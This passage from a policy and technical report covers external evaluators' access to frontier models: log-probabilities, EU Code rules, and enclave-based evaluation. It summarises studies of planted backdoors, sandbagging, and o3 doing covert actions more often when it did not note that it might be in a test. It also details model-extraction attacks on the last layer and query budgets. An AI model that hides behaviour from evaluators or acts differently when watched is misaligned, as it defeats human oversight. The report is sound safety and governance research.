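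A readable chain of thought may also be more useful than log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that it can reveal dangerous reasoning and help an evaluator tell a refusal from a lack of ability. If a model writes out a plan that no one expected, an evaluator can find it by reading, whereas a scoring test would detect it only if the evaluator had already thought of it.

A behaviour with a secret trigger is the hardest kind to find from outputs alone. Goodfire could amplify its planted backdoor because the model occasionally misbehaved without the trigger, which a perfect backdoor would never do. If the old and new logits are identical on every ordinary prompt, their difference is zero, and no value of α will reveal anything. A three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take 10¹⁵ forms, too many to try. Log-probabilities help only if the evaluator has a shortlist of likely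 triggers and knows what reply to expect, since the server can then score each candidate in one pass.

The weights of the two checkpoints would still differ even if their outputs on ordinary prompts didn't. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a white-box method that reduces each matrix of weight changes to its strongest direction, and reports that this can isolate a planted behaviour. That result is the best reason to give an evaluator more than log-probabilities, but the method also needs a trustworthy earlier checkpoint for comparison.

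## What access evaluators get and what rules ask for

Developers publish few details of the terms on which outsiders test their models before release. The available accounts mostly describe evaluators who receive text, sometimes with the raw chain of thought or a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and hardly mention log-probabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice lists logits among the things an evaluator may need, but developers can still argue that a particular test doesn't require them.

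### What developers provided in 2025

The table compares the access that five companies gave external evaluators before releasing a model. Most of it comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which relies partly on the companies' own survey answers. The period for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues. A "helpful-only" model is one that its developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests.

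| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest access before release | Limit on queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early snapshot | A week or less | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | 2 to 3 weeks | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text, with safety filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped |
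| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than 5 weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not given | None |

The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no developer appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's answer contradicts this, but outsiders can't easily check it because xAI didn't name its evaluators.

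OpenAI describes the access it gives external evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For GPT-5, it gave evaluators early checkpoints and some of its own test results. Organisations testing for cyber and biological risks could use the model with and without its safeguards. Several others could read the model's chain of thought directly. Reading it helped them look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

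Some outside experts reviewed OpenAI's methods instead of running tests. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. It then shared records of the tests with outside reviewers over several weeks and changed its training process in response to their comments. OpenAI argues that few organisations outside the major developers could have repeated the work. Reviewers can catch a bad method this way, but they depend on the developer for the data.

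Short access periods and query limits make log-probabilities more useful. If the limit were 1,000 requests a minute, for example, an evaluator could collect about 10 million replies in a week of continuous testing, but would need about 15 million to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in five million replies. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't offer more time could partly compensate by offering log-probabilities. This would work best for short answers and for harmful replies that the evaluator can write down in advance.

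### Why the record on log-probabilities is thin

Charnock and colleagues give one precedent for access to log-probabilities, citing a 2023 OpenAI source. OpenAI's ordinary customers could also get log-probabilities that year, so the precedent doesn't show that evaluators had special access. Neither the Future of Life Institute's comparison nor OpenAI's account of external testing mentions a developer giving log-probabilities to an evaluator or refusing to.

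The absence of log-probabilities from the companies' answers is weak evidence that evaluators never received them. Several companies described their deepest access in identical words, which suggests that they chose from a fixed list of answers. If log-probabilities weren't on the list, a company that provided them might not have said so.

OpenAI's contract excerpts treat the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential, and evaluators need written approval before they publish results from these models. An evaluator who received log-probabilities before a release might therefore need OpenAI's permission to say so.

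The record is clearer for some other kinds of sensitive access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, details of how their safeguards worked, along with known weaknesses and the scores from their safety filters. If leaked, that material could directly help someone misuse a model. Both companies accepted that risk for some government testers, which makes it harder to argue that log-probabilities are too sensitive for any evaluator to see.

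### What researchers and evaluators want

Bucknall and Trager recommended in 2023 that researchers get access to logits, based on a review of 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. They proposed a separate "research API", which would also allow further training and keep old versions of a model available. They counted several options as access to logits, including a top-k list and a service that returns the value for a token the user names.

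Their evidence of demand for logits is fairly limited. Fifteen of the papers were about evaluation, and five of those used only an API. Only the seven robustness papers, which study how models cope with attacks and unfamiliar inputs, tended to use logits and probabilities. Many researchers in the sample also already had the access they needed, since in 32 of the 66 papers the authors or their organisation had built the model.

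In an interview, one doctoral student gave a more practical reason for wanting logits, saying that running enough API requests for statistically significant results could get expensive. Seven interviewees, all mainly at universities, said access to models helped decide which projects they took on. Published papers can't show this effect, because researchers who lack access drop the project before there is anything to publish.

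*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues more broadly for deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite it for the claim that text-only methods have proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors. They also adopt its proposal to combine technical, legal and physical safeguards so that evaluators can study a model without taking it away.

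Apollo Research tests models for deception. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers tested this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

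The experiment required more than ordinary text access because the researchers had to change the model's chain of thought partway through. It also covered only the suspicions of being tested that o3 had written down. Apollo cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which looked for unwritten suspicions in the model's activations. Mythos Preview showed signs of unwritten test awareness in 6.5% of cases and mentioned the possibility of a test in 0.8%. A newer Anthropic method found signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time. Nobody has an independent measure of what a model has noticed, so these rates may reflect the methods as much as the models.

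Apollo therefore asks for the raw chain of thought, activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. Its minimum requirements don't include logits or log-probabilities, which is reasonable for its purpose. An evaluator could use log-probabilities to estimate how likely a model is to write "this looks like a test", but Apollo is most worried about models that recognise a test without writing anything like that.

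Another of Apollo's proposals could still give evaluators log-probabilities. Apollo wants external evaluators to get access equivalent to what a developer's own staff used in their tests, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare harmful replies, for example, relied on log-probabilities from Claude that outsiders can't get. If Anthropic used such forecasts to decide whether a model was safe to release, Apollo's rule would entitle external evaluators to make their own.

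### What developers offer

By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that it intends to release or considers ready for production. It provides deeper access, such as helpful-only models and non-public information, when an evaluation requires it. An evaluator who wants log-probabilities would therefore have to explain why text isn't enough, and OpenAI would decide whether to accept the explanation.

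The industry's collective position is similar. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes external testing as a supplement to internal assessments, for use "where appropriate". This lets developers match access to the purpose of a test, but it also gives them the final say over how closely outsiders can examine their claims.

### The three access levels

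Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level below. They match each level to a standard in the EU Code.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Model access | Text, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions | Further training, sampling controls, log-probabilities | Activations, gradients, full logits |
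| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Very large gains, or when release depends on the results |

Log-probabilities belong to Level 2 and full logits to Level 3, but log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary reveal almost as much as logits. The number of tokens covered matters more for secrecy than which of the two evaluators receive. A full distribution reveals far more about the last layer than a top-five list, though both could count as Level 2.

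Level 2 also doesn't guarantee that evaluators can get log-probabilities for text they supply, which is what they need most. Charnock and colleagues define log-probability access as viewing the log-probabilities of output tokens, so a developer could comply by returning one number for each token the model wrote. Likelihood-based tests, membership inference and direct measurement of rare replies all require the server to score supplied text. A useful version of Level 2 would have to include this scoring explicitly.

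How well the levels match the Code's standards is also debatable. The paper treats Level 1 as current best practice, but the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, not the 20 business days that Level 1 requires. For Level 2, the paper cites access that companies offered at different times, including sampling controls in 2022 and log-probabilities in 2023. These examples show that each part is feasible, but not that any evaluator has had all of them together.

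Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. They suggest safeguards such as access through an API, which keeps the model's weights on the developer's servers. This protects the weights from direct copying but doesn't stop the last-layer attack, which Carlini and colleagues carried out entirely through an API. When evaluators get log-probabilities, protection against that attack would have to come from limits on what the API returns and how often, or from control over where the evaluator works.

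### What the EU Code requires

The Code is voluntary. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, or they can show this in another way. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and the experts who drafted it assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies.

The main rule on access is in an appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers must give their evaluation teams "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)" and chains of thought. The next part of the appendix extends this requirement to independent external evaluators. Log-probabilities aren't listed by name, but they would presumably count as another form of raw output.

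The Code's glossary, reproduced online in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines two words that affect how strong this rule is. "Including" introduces a minimum, not optional examples. "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing a systemic risk. Together, these definitions suggest that logits are part of the minimum whenever a risk assessment needs them, and that a developer may withhold them when it doesn't.

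Whether logit access is "necessary" depends on the test. If an evaluator wants to know how often a model answers short biology questions correctly, the developer could reasonably refuse to provide logits and offer more samples instead, since the Code also requires enough computing power for long tests and repeat runs. The evaluator would have a stronger claim to logits when measuring the rate of a harmful reply that occurs once in a billion attempts, because no realistic number of samples would be enough to estimate it.

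The Code's three standards differ in ambition. "Best practice" means what providers accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If no provider gave evaluators log-probabilities, withholding them could count as best practice. "State of the art" avoids this circularity because it refers to the forefront of research, governance and technology.

Charnock and colleagues treat their Level 1, which corresponds to best practice, as the minimum under the Code, but warn that it may not be enough. The Code's introduction supports a stricter reading, since it says that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If Level 2 is the state of the art, as Charnock and colleagues argue, evaluators of the most capable models should often receive log-probabilities.

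The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods, which is less strict than some accounts suggest. The period covers designing, debugging, running and analysing an evaluation, and some of that work doesn't require the model. A developer could therefore argue that two weeks of model access within a four-week project is enough. Evaluators might disagree if they can't try out their tests on the model until the last week.

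Under the Code, developers may also consider the security risks of deeper access, and external evaluators must have suitable security procedures and agree to keep commercial information confidential. For unreleased models, the Code suggests limiting the rate of outputs as one way to stop people from extracting parameters.

Developers are not allowed to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission. This protection stops a company from studying the test questions and training its model to pass them. It also makes extraction harder to detect, because the company might not notice someone collecting distributions in the pattern of a last-layer attack. A developer could still count requests and limit the size of each reply without reading the requests or replies, or ask the evaluator to agree to narrow monitoring.

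After release, developers must give external evaluators free access to the most capable public version of the model, a version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought. This list doesn't mention logits, so the Code supports access to log-probabilities more strongly before release than after it. This makes the Code less useful to anyone who wants to use log-probabilities to check whether the public model has changed. Developers may normally delay publication of these evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days.

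### AEF-1 and the Commission's powers

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, takes a similar approach to the Code. As quoted by Charnock and colleagues, it requires that evaluators have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends giving them the system prompt, details of the training data, the developer's own test results and known weaknesses, where relevant. Charnock and colleagues' account of the standard's requirements doesn't mention logits or log-probabilities.

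The AEF-1 test works well when the developer's claim is precise. If a developer claims that its model's token probabilities are well calibrated, an evaluator can't check this without log-probabilities. But if the claim is that the model can't help a novice make a weapon, the developer and the evaluator could argue for a long time about which outputs are sufficient.

The European Commission can now intervene in such disputes. It gained the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview doesn't specify whether access to a model includes its logits.

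The Commission's AI Office may already know more than the public about what evaluators receive. Companies that follow the Code must tell the AI Office what access they gave their own teams and external evaluators, or have the evaluators report this directly. The AI Office could use these reports to find cases where a company's staff used log-probabilities and the external evaluators had only text. The public may never see this comparison, because companies need only publish summaries and are allowed to remove sensitive commercial information.

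### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. It is unconfirmed whether either commitment covers access to log-probabilities, activations or weights.

Evaluators embedded in a company don't necessarily get deeper technical access. They might use the same research tools as the staff, or they might have only an interface that returns text. Apollo's proposal for equal access would be easier to enforce with embedded evaluators, because they could see which tools the developer's own safety team uses and ask for the same ones.

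## Graded and time-limited access

A developer that agrees to share log-probabilities must also decide how many to return, at what precision and for how long. Full distributions would satisfy nearly every evaluator but would also supply everything needed for the last-layer attack. Narrower access can support most evaluations if the developer chooses the right limits.

### Who might misuse the access

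A dishonest evaluator is the hardest person to guard against, because they have a valid account, know the limits and can hide an attack among weeks of ordinary tests. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but warn that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A contract gives some protection, since the developer knows who signed it.

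Someone who steals an honest evaluator's password has not signed any agreement on how to use the access. They can do whatever the account allows until it expires or someone notices, and they may also find old results on the evaluator's computers.

An evaluator might save full distributions to measure calibration, then publish the files by mistake. Anyone who downloads them can work out the model's hidden dimension without attacking the developer. Monitoring wouldn't catch this, because the evaluator's queries were legitimate. The developer can only return fewer numbers and require the evaluator to delete them after use.

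Limits on the server's output are therefore the most useful safeguard, because they work no matter who ends up with the numbers.

### A query budget

Suppose a model has a hidden dimension h of 4,096 and a vocabulary V of 100,000 tokens. To find h, an attacker needs values for slightly more than h tokens after each of slightly more than h prompts. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not published measurements. They assume that the attacker initially knows nothing about the weights, can choose any prompt and token, and receives exact values that all come from the same last layer.

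| Server returns | Purpose | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full distributions | Find h | Slightly more than 4,096 distributions (nine replies of 500 tokens) |
| One number per query | Find h | h², or about 17 million numbers |
| One number per query | Copy the whole last layer | V × h, or about 410 million numbers |
| One number per query | Score 10,000 four-option questions | 40,000 numbers |

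The honest test uses about 0.24% of the numbers needed to find h. A limit of one million numbers would allow 25 tests of this size, while an attacker would need about 17 times the limit to find h. The margin is wider for larger models, since an attacker would need about 268 million numbers for an h of 16,384.

The developer should count the logits and log-probabilities it returns rather than the requests, because a single request can return hundreds of full distributions. It should keep one total for everyone with access to the same last layer, or two evaluators could each stay under the limit and pool their results. A new checkpoint shouldn't automatically reset the total, since further training sometimes leaves the last layer unchanged.

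Carlini and colleagues see several problems with a similar limit for ordinary customers. The threshold would have to be unrelated to h, because otherwise anyone who learned it could work out h. The provider would also have to record every user's queries and pool them to catch people with several accounts, which creates privacy risks. These problems are smaller when the users are a handful of organisations under contract.

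With server-side scoring, an evaluator can get one total for a whole answer instead of one number per token. This saves most of the budget, but totals still need a limit because they don't hide the individual values. An attacker can score the first nine tokens of a reply, then the first ten, and subtract the first total from the second to get the log-probability of the tenth token.

Some tests can return even less information. Liu and colleagues describe a way to measure how much of a protected text a model would reproduce at a temperature of zero. The server runs the text through the model once, checks whether each correct token ranks first, and counts the passages in which all of them do. Generating a continuation from every starting point would take 47,550 passes through the model for a 1,000-token text and 50-token passages. The auditor needs only the final percentage, which reveals almost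 nothing about the model's last layer.

### A fixed list of permitted answers

A developer could also let evaluators see log-probabilities for only a fixed list of k answer tokens, such as the letters A to D. The results would then form a table with k rows, so its rank would be at most k however many prompts an attacker sent. With four permitted tokens, even a million prompts would reveal at most four independent directions, so the rank could not distinguish a model of width 4,096 from one of width 16,384.

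Carlini and colleagues also noted that the values of any set of tokens larger than the hidden dimension h are normally enough to reveal h. The list therefore has to stay short and fixed. If evaluators could submit a new list of 40 tokens with each request, 103 lists would cover 4,097 different tokens, normally enough to reveal a hidden dimension of 4,096. A shared list of 100 tokens, far fewer than even GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, would have room for the letters, the digits, "yes", "no" and some common labels, with variants for spacing and capitals.

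The list supports most multiple-choice tests, yes-or-no questions about a model's behaviour, and confidence scores that the model states as a digit. It also supports precise comparisons between two versions of a model, where log-probabilities save the most requests. Evaluators can't use it to score answers written as sentences, calculate perplexity, check for training data or measure the chance of a particular harmful reply.

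The server should return the original log-probabilities for the k tokens it lists, because rescaling their probabilities to add up to one would hide how often the model would choose a token outside the list. The original values also include the normalising term, which depends on the whole vocabulary, even though the server lists only k tokens.

### Top-k output

Unlike a fixed list, top-k output covers different tokens for each prompt. Without logit bias, it still gives the last-layer attack too little information. Each new prompt adds an internal vector of 4,096 unknown numbers, while a top-20 list supplies only 20 known ones, so collecting more lists adds unknowns faster than information. This counting argument applies to the rank method and does not rule out other attacks.

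The effect on distillation is less clear. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on school mathematics. Its score on the GSM8K test rose from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to pass this gain to a copy of the original model, using different outputs from the trained one:

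| Student learned from | Score | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k lists | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full distributions | 26.9% | 56% |
| Written solutions | 43.0% | 96% |
| Written solutions and logits | 45.7% | 103% |

The first two students received the teacher's probabilities on the test's prompts but none of the teacher's written solutions, which explains much of their poor performance. The last two rows matter more because an evaluator normally receives text. Adding logits to the written solutions raised the score by only 2.7 points, and part of that gain may come from the last student's extra training text.

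Shortening the list of log-probabilities didn't reliably prevent copying. When Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with programming, students trained on top-k lists recovered 46% of the gain, those trained on full distributions recovered 44%, and those trained on generated text recovered all of it. The students started from the same model as their teachers, which makes copying easier. Even so, the results suggest that a developer who already trusts an evaluator with unlimited text adds little distillation risk by including a short list of log-probabilities.

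The main drawback for the evaluator is that a top-20 list omits all other tokens, which held an average of 18% of the probability in Nie and colleagues' mathematics model. The list can show which answer is most likely, but not whether an omitted dangerous token has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

### Rounding

Rounding may not be enough to protect full distributions, because the last-layer attack works even with a lot of imprecision. Carlini and colleagues reduced the precision of Llama 7B's weights from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, and found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries.

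Later tests with noise suggest how coarse the rounding would have to be. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) attacked Mistral 7B, which has an h of 4,096, using logit vectors from 10,000 prompts. When they added 0.1 to the logits of a random half of the tokens, the singular values still dropped sharply at 4,096. Adding 0.5 left a visible bend there, and adding 1 removed it.

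Rounding to one decimal place causes a typical error of about 0.03, smaller than the variation of 0.05 in the noise that failed. Matching the noise that worked would require rounding to the nearest 1.7, which could make a reported probability wrong by a factor of up to 2.4. This comparison is rough because rounding errors aren't quite the same as random noise.

Modest rounding may not hide even the number format. Between 16 and 32, the BF16 format can represent only multiples of 1/8, so gaps of 0.125 between logits would still show at two decimal places. If the API also accepts logit bias, a user can undo the rounding by adjusting the bias in small steps and noting when the reported value changes.

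### Added noise

If the server generates new noise for every request, an attacker can remove it by averaging repeated results. In Boyle and colleagues' tests, independent noise stopped hiding h after about 40 repetitions. They therefore calculate the noise from the model's internal vector and a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same noise. This noise still hid h when they averaged 50 sets of results, the most they tried.

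They also tried to preserve the order of the logits with a "softplus" method, which stretches the logits with an order-preserving curve and then adds noise. The table shows how several versions affected Mistral 7B. The third column gives the share of probability that moved to different tokens.

| Change to the logits | MMLU score | Probability moved | Hid h in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 0 | No |
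| Add 1 to 25% of tokens | 54.6% | 0.18 | Yes |
| Gaussian noise on 25% of tokens | 55.3% | 0.14 | Yes |
| Gaussian noise on 50% of tokens | 53.7% | 0.23 | Yes |
| Softplus alone | 57.8% | 0.48 | No |
| Softplus and Gaussian noise on 25% of tokens | 56.6% | 0.50 | Yes |

The method in the last row suits customers, because the model's top choices hardly change, but it serves evaluators poorly. It moves half of the probability to different tokens, so evaluators can no longer use the numbers to measure calibration or the chance of a rare reply. Boyle and colleagues also change the logits before the model picks a token, which lowers the model's test scores. A developer could avoid that drop by adding noise only to the reported numbers, but those numbers would still be wrong.

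The damage depends on what the evaluator calculates. Suppose the server adds Gaussian noise to the log-probabilities it reports, and the evaluator either averages 10,000 of them or uses them to estimate the probability of one harmful 50-token reply. The last two columns give the factor by which the reply's estimated probability could be too high or too low, with 95% confidence.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Standard error of the benchmark mean | One reply, noise added once to the total | One reply, noise added to each token |
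|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 7 | 1 million |

A benchmark's mean log-probability remains usable with either level of noise, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 inflates an average of small probabilities by about 65% unless the evaluator corrects for it. For a reply with a true probability of one in a billion, noise of that size on the total could give an estimate anywhere from one in 7 billion to one in 140 million. That may be accurate enough to judge whether a risk deserves attention, but noise on every token makes the estimate useless. If the server uses the same noise each time, repeating the request doesn't reduce either error.

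Noise is a poor substitute for returning fewer numbers. An evaluator who receives four values per question can't learn that a model's width is 4,096 even if all four are exact, so adding noise would reduce precision without protecting anything. Noise makes more sense when an evaluator needs many full distributions and will only average them.

### Limits per prompt and monitoring

A last-layer attack needs values for thousands of different tokens after the same prompt, whereas a four-option question needs four. Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting the number of logit-bias queries for any one prompt. An evaluator's account could have a similar limit, such as 100 values per prompt. Honest users would rarely reach it, and the rank method would fail however many prompts the attacker tried, by the same counting argument as for top-k lists.

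An attacker might get around this limit by using almost identical prompts. Morris and colleagues found in their synonym test that changing one early word has little effect on the later probabilities of likely tokens, so an attacker could collect 100 values from each of 41 long prompts that differ by a word and treat the results as if they came from one prompt. The differences would act like noise, and it is unclear whether they would be small enough for the attack to work. This is one reason to limit the total as well.

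The server can enforce a limit per prompt without storing the evaluator's prompts. It can use a secret key to turn each prompt into a short code, then record how many values it has returned for that code. The EU's Code of Practice still requires the evaluator's permission to analyze test inputs, so the contract should describe exactly what the server records.

Detecting suspicious behaviour more generally is less reliable. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers in earlier work have often defeated such detectors. Liu and colleagues suggest slowing or blocking sequences of queries that look like attempts to extract training data, provided the developer can tell who sent them. Evaluators' accounts meet that condition, but safety evaluators deliberately send dangerous requests, repeat prompts with tiny changes and score replies that the model would almost never write. A detector trained on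 ordinary customers might therefore block them mid-test.

Monitoring works better with a plan agreed in advance. If an evaluator says that a test has 10,000 questions with four answers each, the developer can investigate when the account requests its 50,000th number. Charnock and colleagues also recommend recording who connected and what they did, and giving evaluators only the access their role requires. These measures help against a dishonest evaluator or a thief only when the outputs are narrow. If the server returns full distributions, an attacker needs only nine replies and will have finished before anyone reads the records.

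### Changing the last layer

The developer could instead keep the API unchanged and change the model. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the last layer with two layers and a non-linear step between them, so that the rank argument no longer holds. To hide the pattern, the first layer's output would have to be wider than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second layer alone would need more than 10 billion weights, compared with 410 million in the original last layer.

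A less demanding option is to disguise the model's width by adding random extra dimensions, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2 Small. Evaluators could still run every test in the usual way. But if the server draws new random numbers for every request, repeating each prompt and averaging the results might expose the real width. This worked against independent noise in Boyle and colleagues' tests. Generating the random numbers from the prompt and a secret key should prevent it.

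### What a time limit achieves

Expiry alone doesn't prevent extraction. The next table shows how long extraction would take one account at two request rates if each request returned one number.

| Task | 10,000 requests a minute | 100 requests a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Score 10,000 four-option questions | 4 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| Find h | 28 hours | 117 days |
| Copy the whole last layer | 28 days | 7.8 years |

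At the higher rate, an attacker could find h on the second day of a project. The Code's example of a 20-business-day evaluation lasts about four weeks, almost long enough to copy the whole layer at this rate. At the lower rate, four weeks of continuous use yields about 4 million numbers, a quarter of what the attacker needs to find h. The time limit helps only because, combined with the rate limit, it caps the total number of values an attacker can collect. A direct cap on that total would do the same without a deadline.

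Expiry is more useful against stolen passwords. Charnock and colleagues mention temporary accounts that switch off automatically, a common practice in other industries. Without automatic expiry, a thief might find a forgotten account a year after the project ended. Credentials that expire after a day, requiring the evaluator to sign in again, would protect the developer better than a shorter project because a thief could use a stolen password only briefly.

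A fixed end date also gives both sides a time to review the records. The developer can compare the number of values returned with the agreed plan, and the evaluator can confirm that it has deleted the raw outputs. The review comes too late to prevent a successful attack, but the developer may still learn who was responsible. The prospect of a review may also deter a dishonest evaluator who wants future work.

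OpenAI treated the widths of its retired models as harmless to publish. By the same reasoning, a developer could offer full distributions in the last months before a model's retirement, so that researchers could test methods for measuring calibration or forecasting rare behaviour. This access would come too late to influence the model's release. It would also be unsafe if a newer model used the same last layer, and a rival could still use the outputs for distillation.

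Short deadlines make evaluators' work harder. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators need time to design tests, fix mistakes and run the tests again. They also want access to the same model after a newer version replaces it, because otherwise other people can't repeat the results. A developer could accommodate these needs by keeping narrow access open for months and making richer outputs available only for short periods. The budget should also allow for mistakes. Running the 40,000-number test ten times would still use only 2.4% of the numbers needed to find h.

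Access for log-probability tracking, which detects changes to a model, hardly needs a time limit. A repeated prompt gives essentially the same internal vector each time, so an evaluator learns little more about the last layer from years of readings than from the first day's. Closing the account when the evaluation ends would prevent the evaluator from comparing later readings with earlier ones to detect changes.

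### The least access for each use

The developer can sometimes do the sensitive calculation itself and return only the result. For example, Goodfire's method of amplifying the difference between two checkpoints uses full distributions from both models at every token, but the evaluator needs only the generated text. The developer's server could run both models and let the evaluator choose the amplification strength without releasing any log-probabilities.

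With a reasoning model, the server can score an answer after a chain of thought, or include the chain's probability in a total, without showing the chain. The table applies to APIs without logit bias.

| Evaluator's use | Least access that supports it | Most important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, open-ended answers and stated confidence | Text | Enough requests for repeated runs |
| Multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests | Log-probabilities for a fixed list of about 100 tokens | No changes to the list |
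| Whether token probabilities predict errors | Log-probability of each token in the model's final answer | None for the hidden reasoning |
| Choosing between answers written as sentences | One total and a token count per supplied answer | Total budget |
| Whether a benchmark leaked into training | Average log-probability for its published and private halves | Number of groups scored |
| How much protected text the model reproduces | Share of passages it would reproduce | Number of texts scored |
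| Chance of a harmful reply written in advance | One total per reply, with no noise on individual tokens | Total budget |
| Estimating a behaviour by sampling under an altered prompt | Text, and one total per reply under each prompt | Total budget |
| Searching for prompts that trigger a known reply | One total per attempt | A larger budget, with review during the search |
| Detecting a changed model | Top-20 list for one token after a few fixed prompts | No new prompts without approval |
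| Finding unknown differences between two checkpoints | Text sampled on the server from amplified logits | Access to the older checkpoint |
| Checking which model produced an output | One full distribution, sent to a trusted third party that holds the ellipsoid | No bulk collection |
| Finding a backdoor that leaves ordinary outputs unchanged | Weights of both checkpoints | Graded API access is not enough |

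## Running evaluations inside the developer's security boundary

Server-side scoring works only if the developer already offers the calculation an evaluator needs. For other calculations, evaluators could send their own code to run inside the developer's security boundary. The code could use full output distributions, or even the weights, and only approved results would leave the boundary.

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure calibration on 10,000 questions, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. One distribution per question comes to a billion log-probabilities. An evaluator who exported them would have more than twice as many distributions as it takes to find a hidden dimension of 4,096. If the calculation runs inside the developer's security boundary, the evaluator leaves with only the expected calibration error and perhaps the ten points of a reliability diagram.

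Running the code on the developer's computers is simplest, but the developer could then read the test questions or, in principle, fake the results. Several proposals therefore use secure enclaves, which protect the evaluator as well as the developer.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a section of a computer whose memory the chip keeps encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The general name for this technology is confidential computing. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how two organisations can use an enclave without showing each other their secrets.

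The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The chip also creates a temporary key whenever an enclave starts, encrypts the enclave's memory with it, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

The enclave uses the private key to prove what software it is running. It calculates a hash of the software, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes, and signs the hash with the key to produce an attestation. If the software is public, an outsider can build a copy, calculate its hash and check that it matches the signed one.

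The protection fails if the cloud company and the chip maker work together, or if someone finds a serious flaw in the software inside the enclave. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, discusses the technology's current limitations and the remaining risks for users.

### From submitted code to released results

Trask and colleagues divide an evaluation into seven steps, which both sides manage with PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined:

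1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and the test code. Neither side sends anything yet.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks that the enclave is running the expected software.
4. If necessary, each side uploads a mock model or mock questions, which the other can use to debug its code.
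5. Each side uploads its real code and private material. Either may black out parts of its code.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves or refuses it. The software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as agreed.

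In the calibration example, the developer would see the formula for ECE but not the questions, while the evaluator would receive the final figures without seeing the weights or the distributions.

### What the pilots ran

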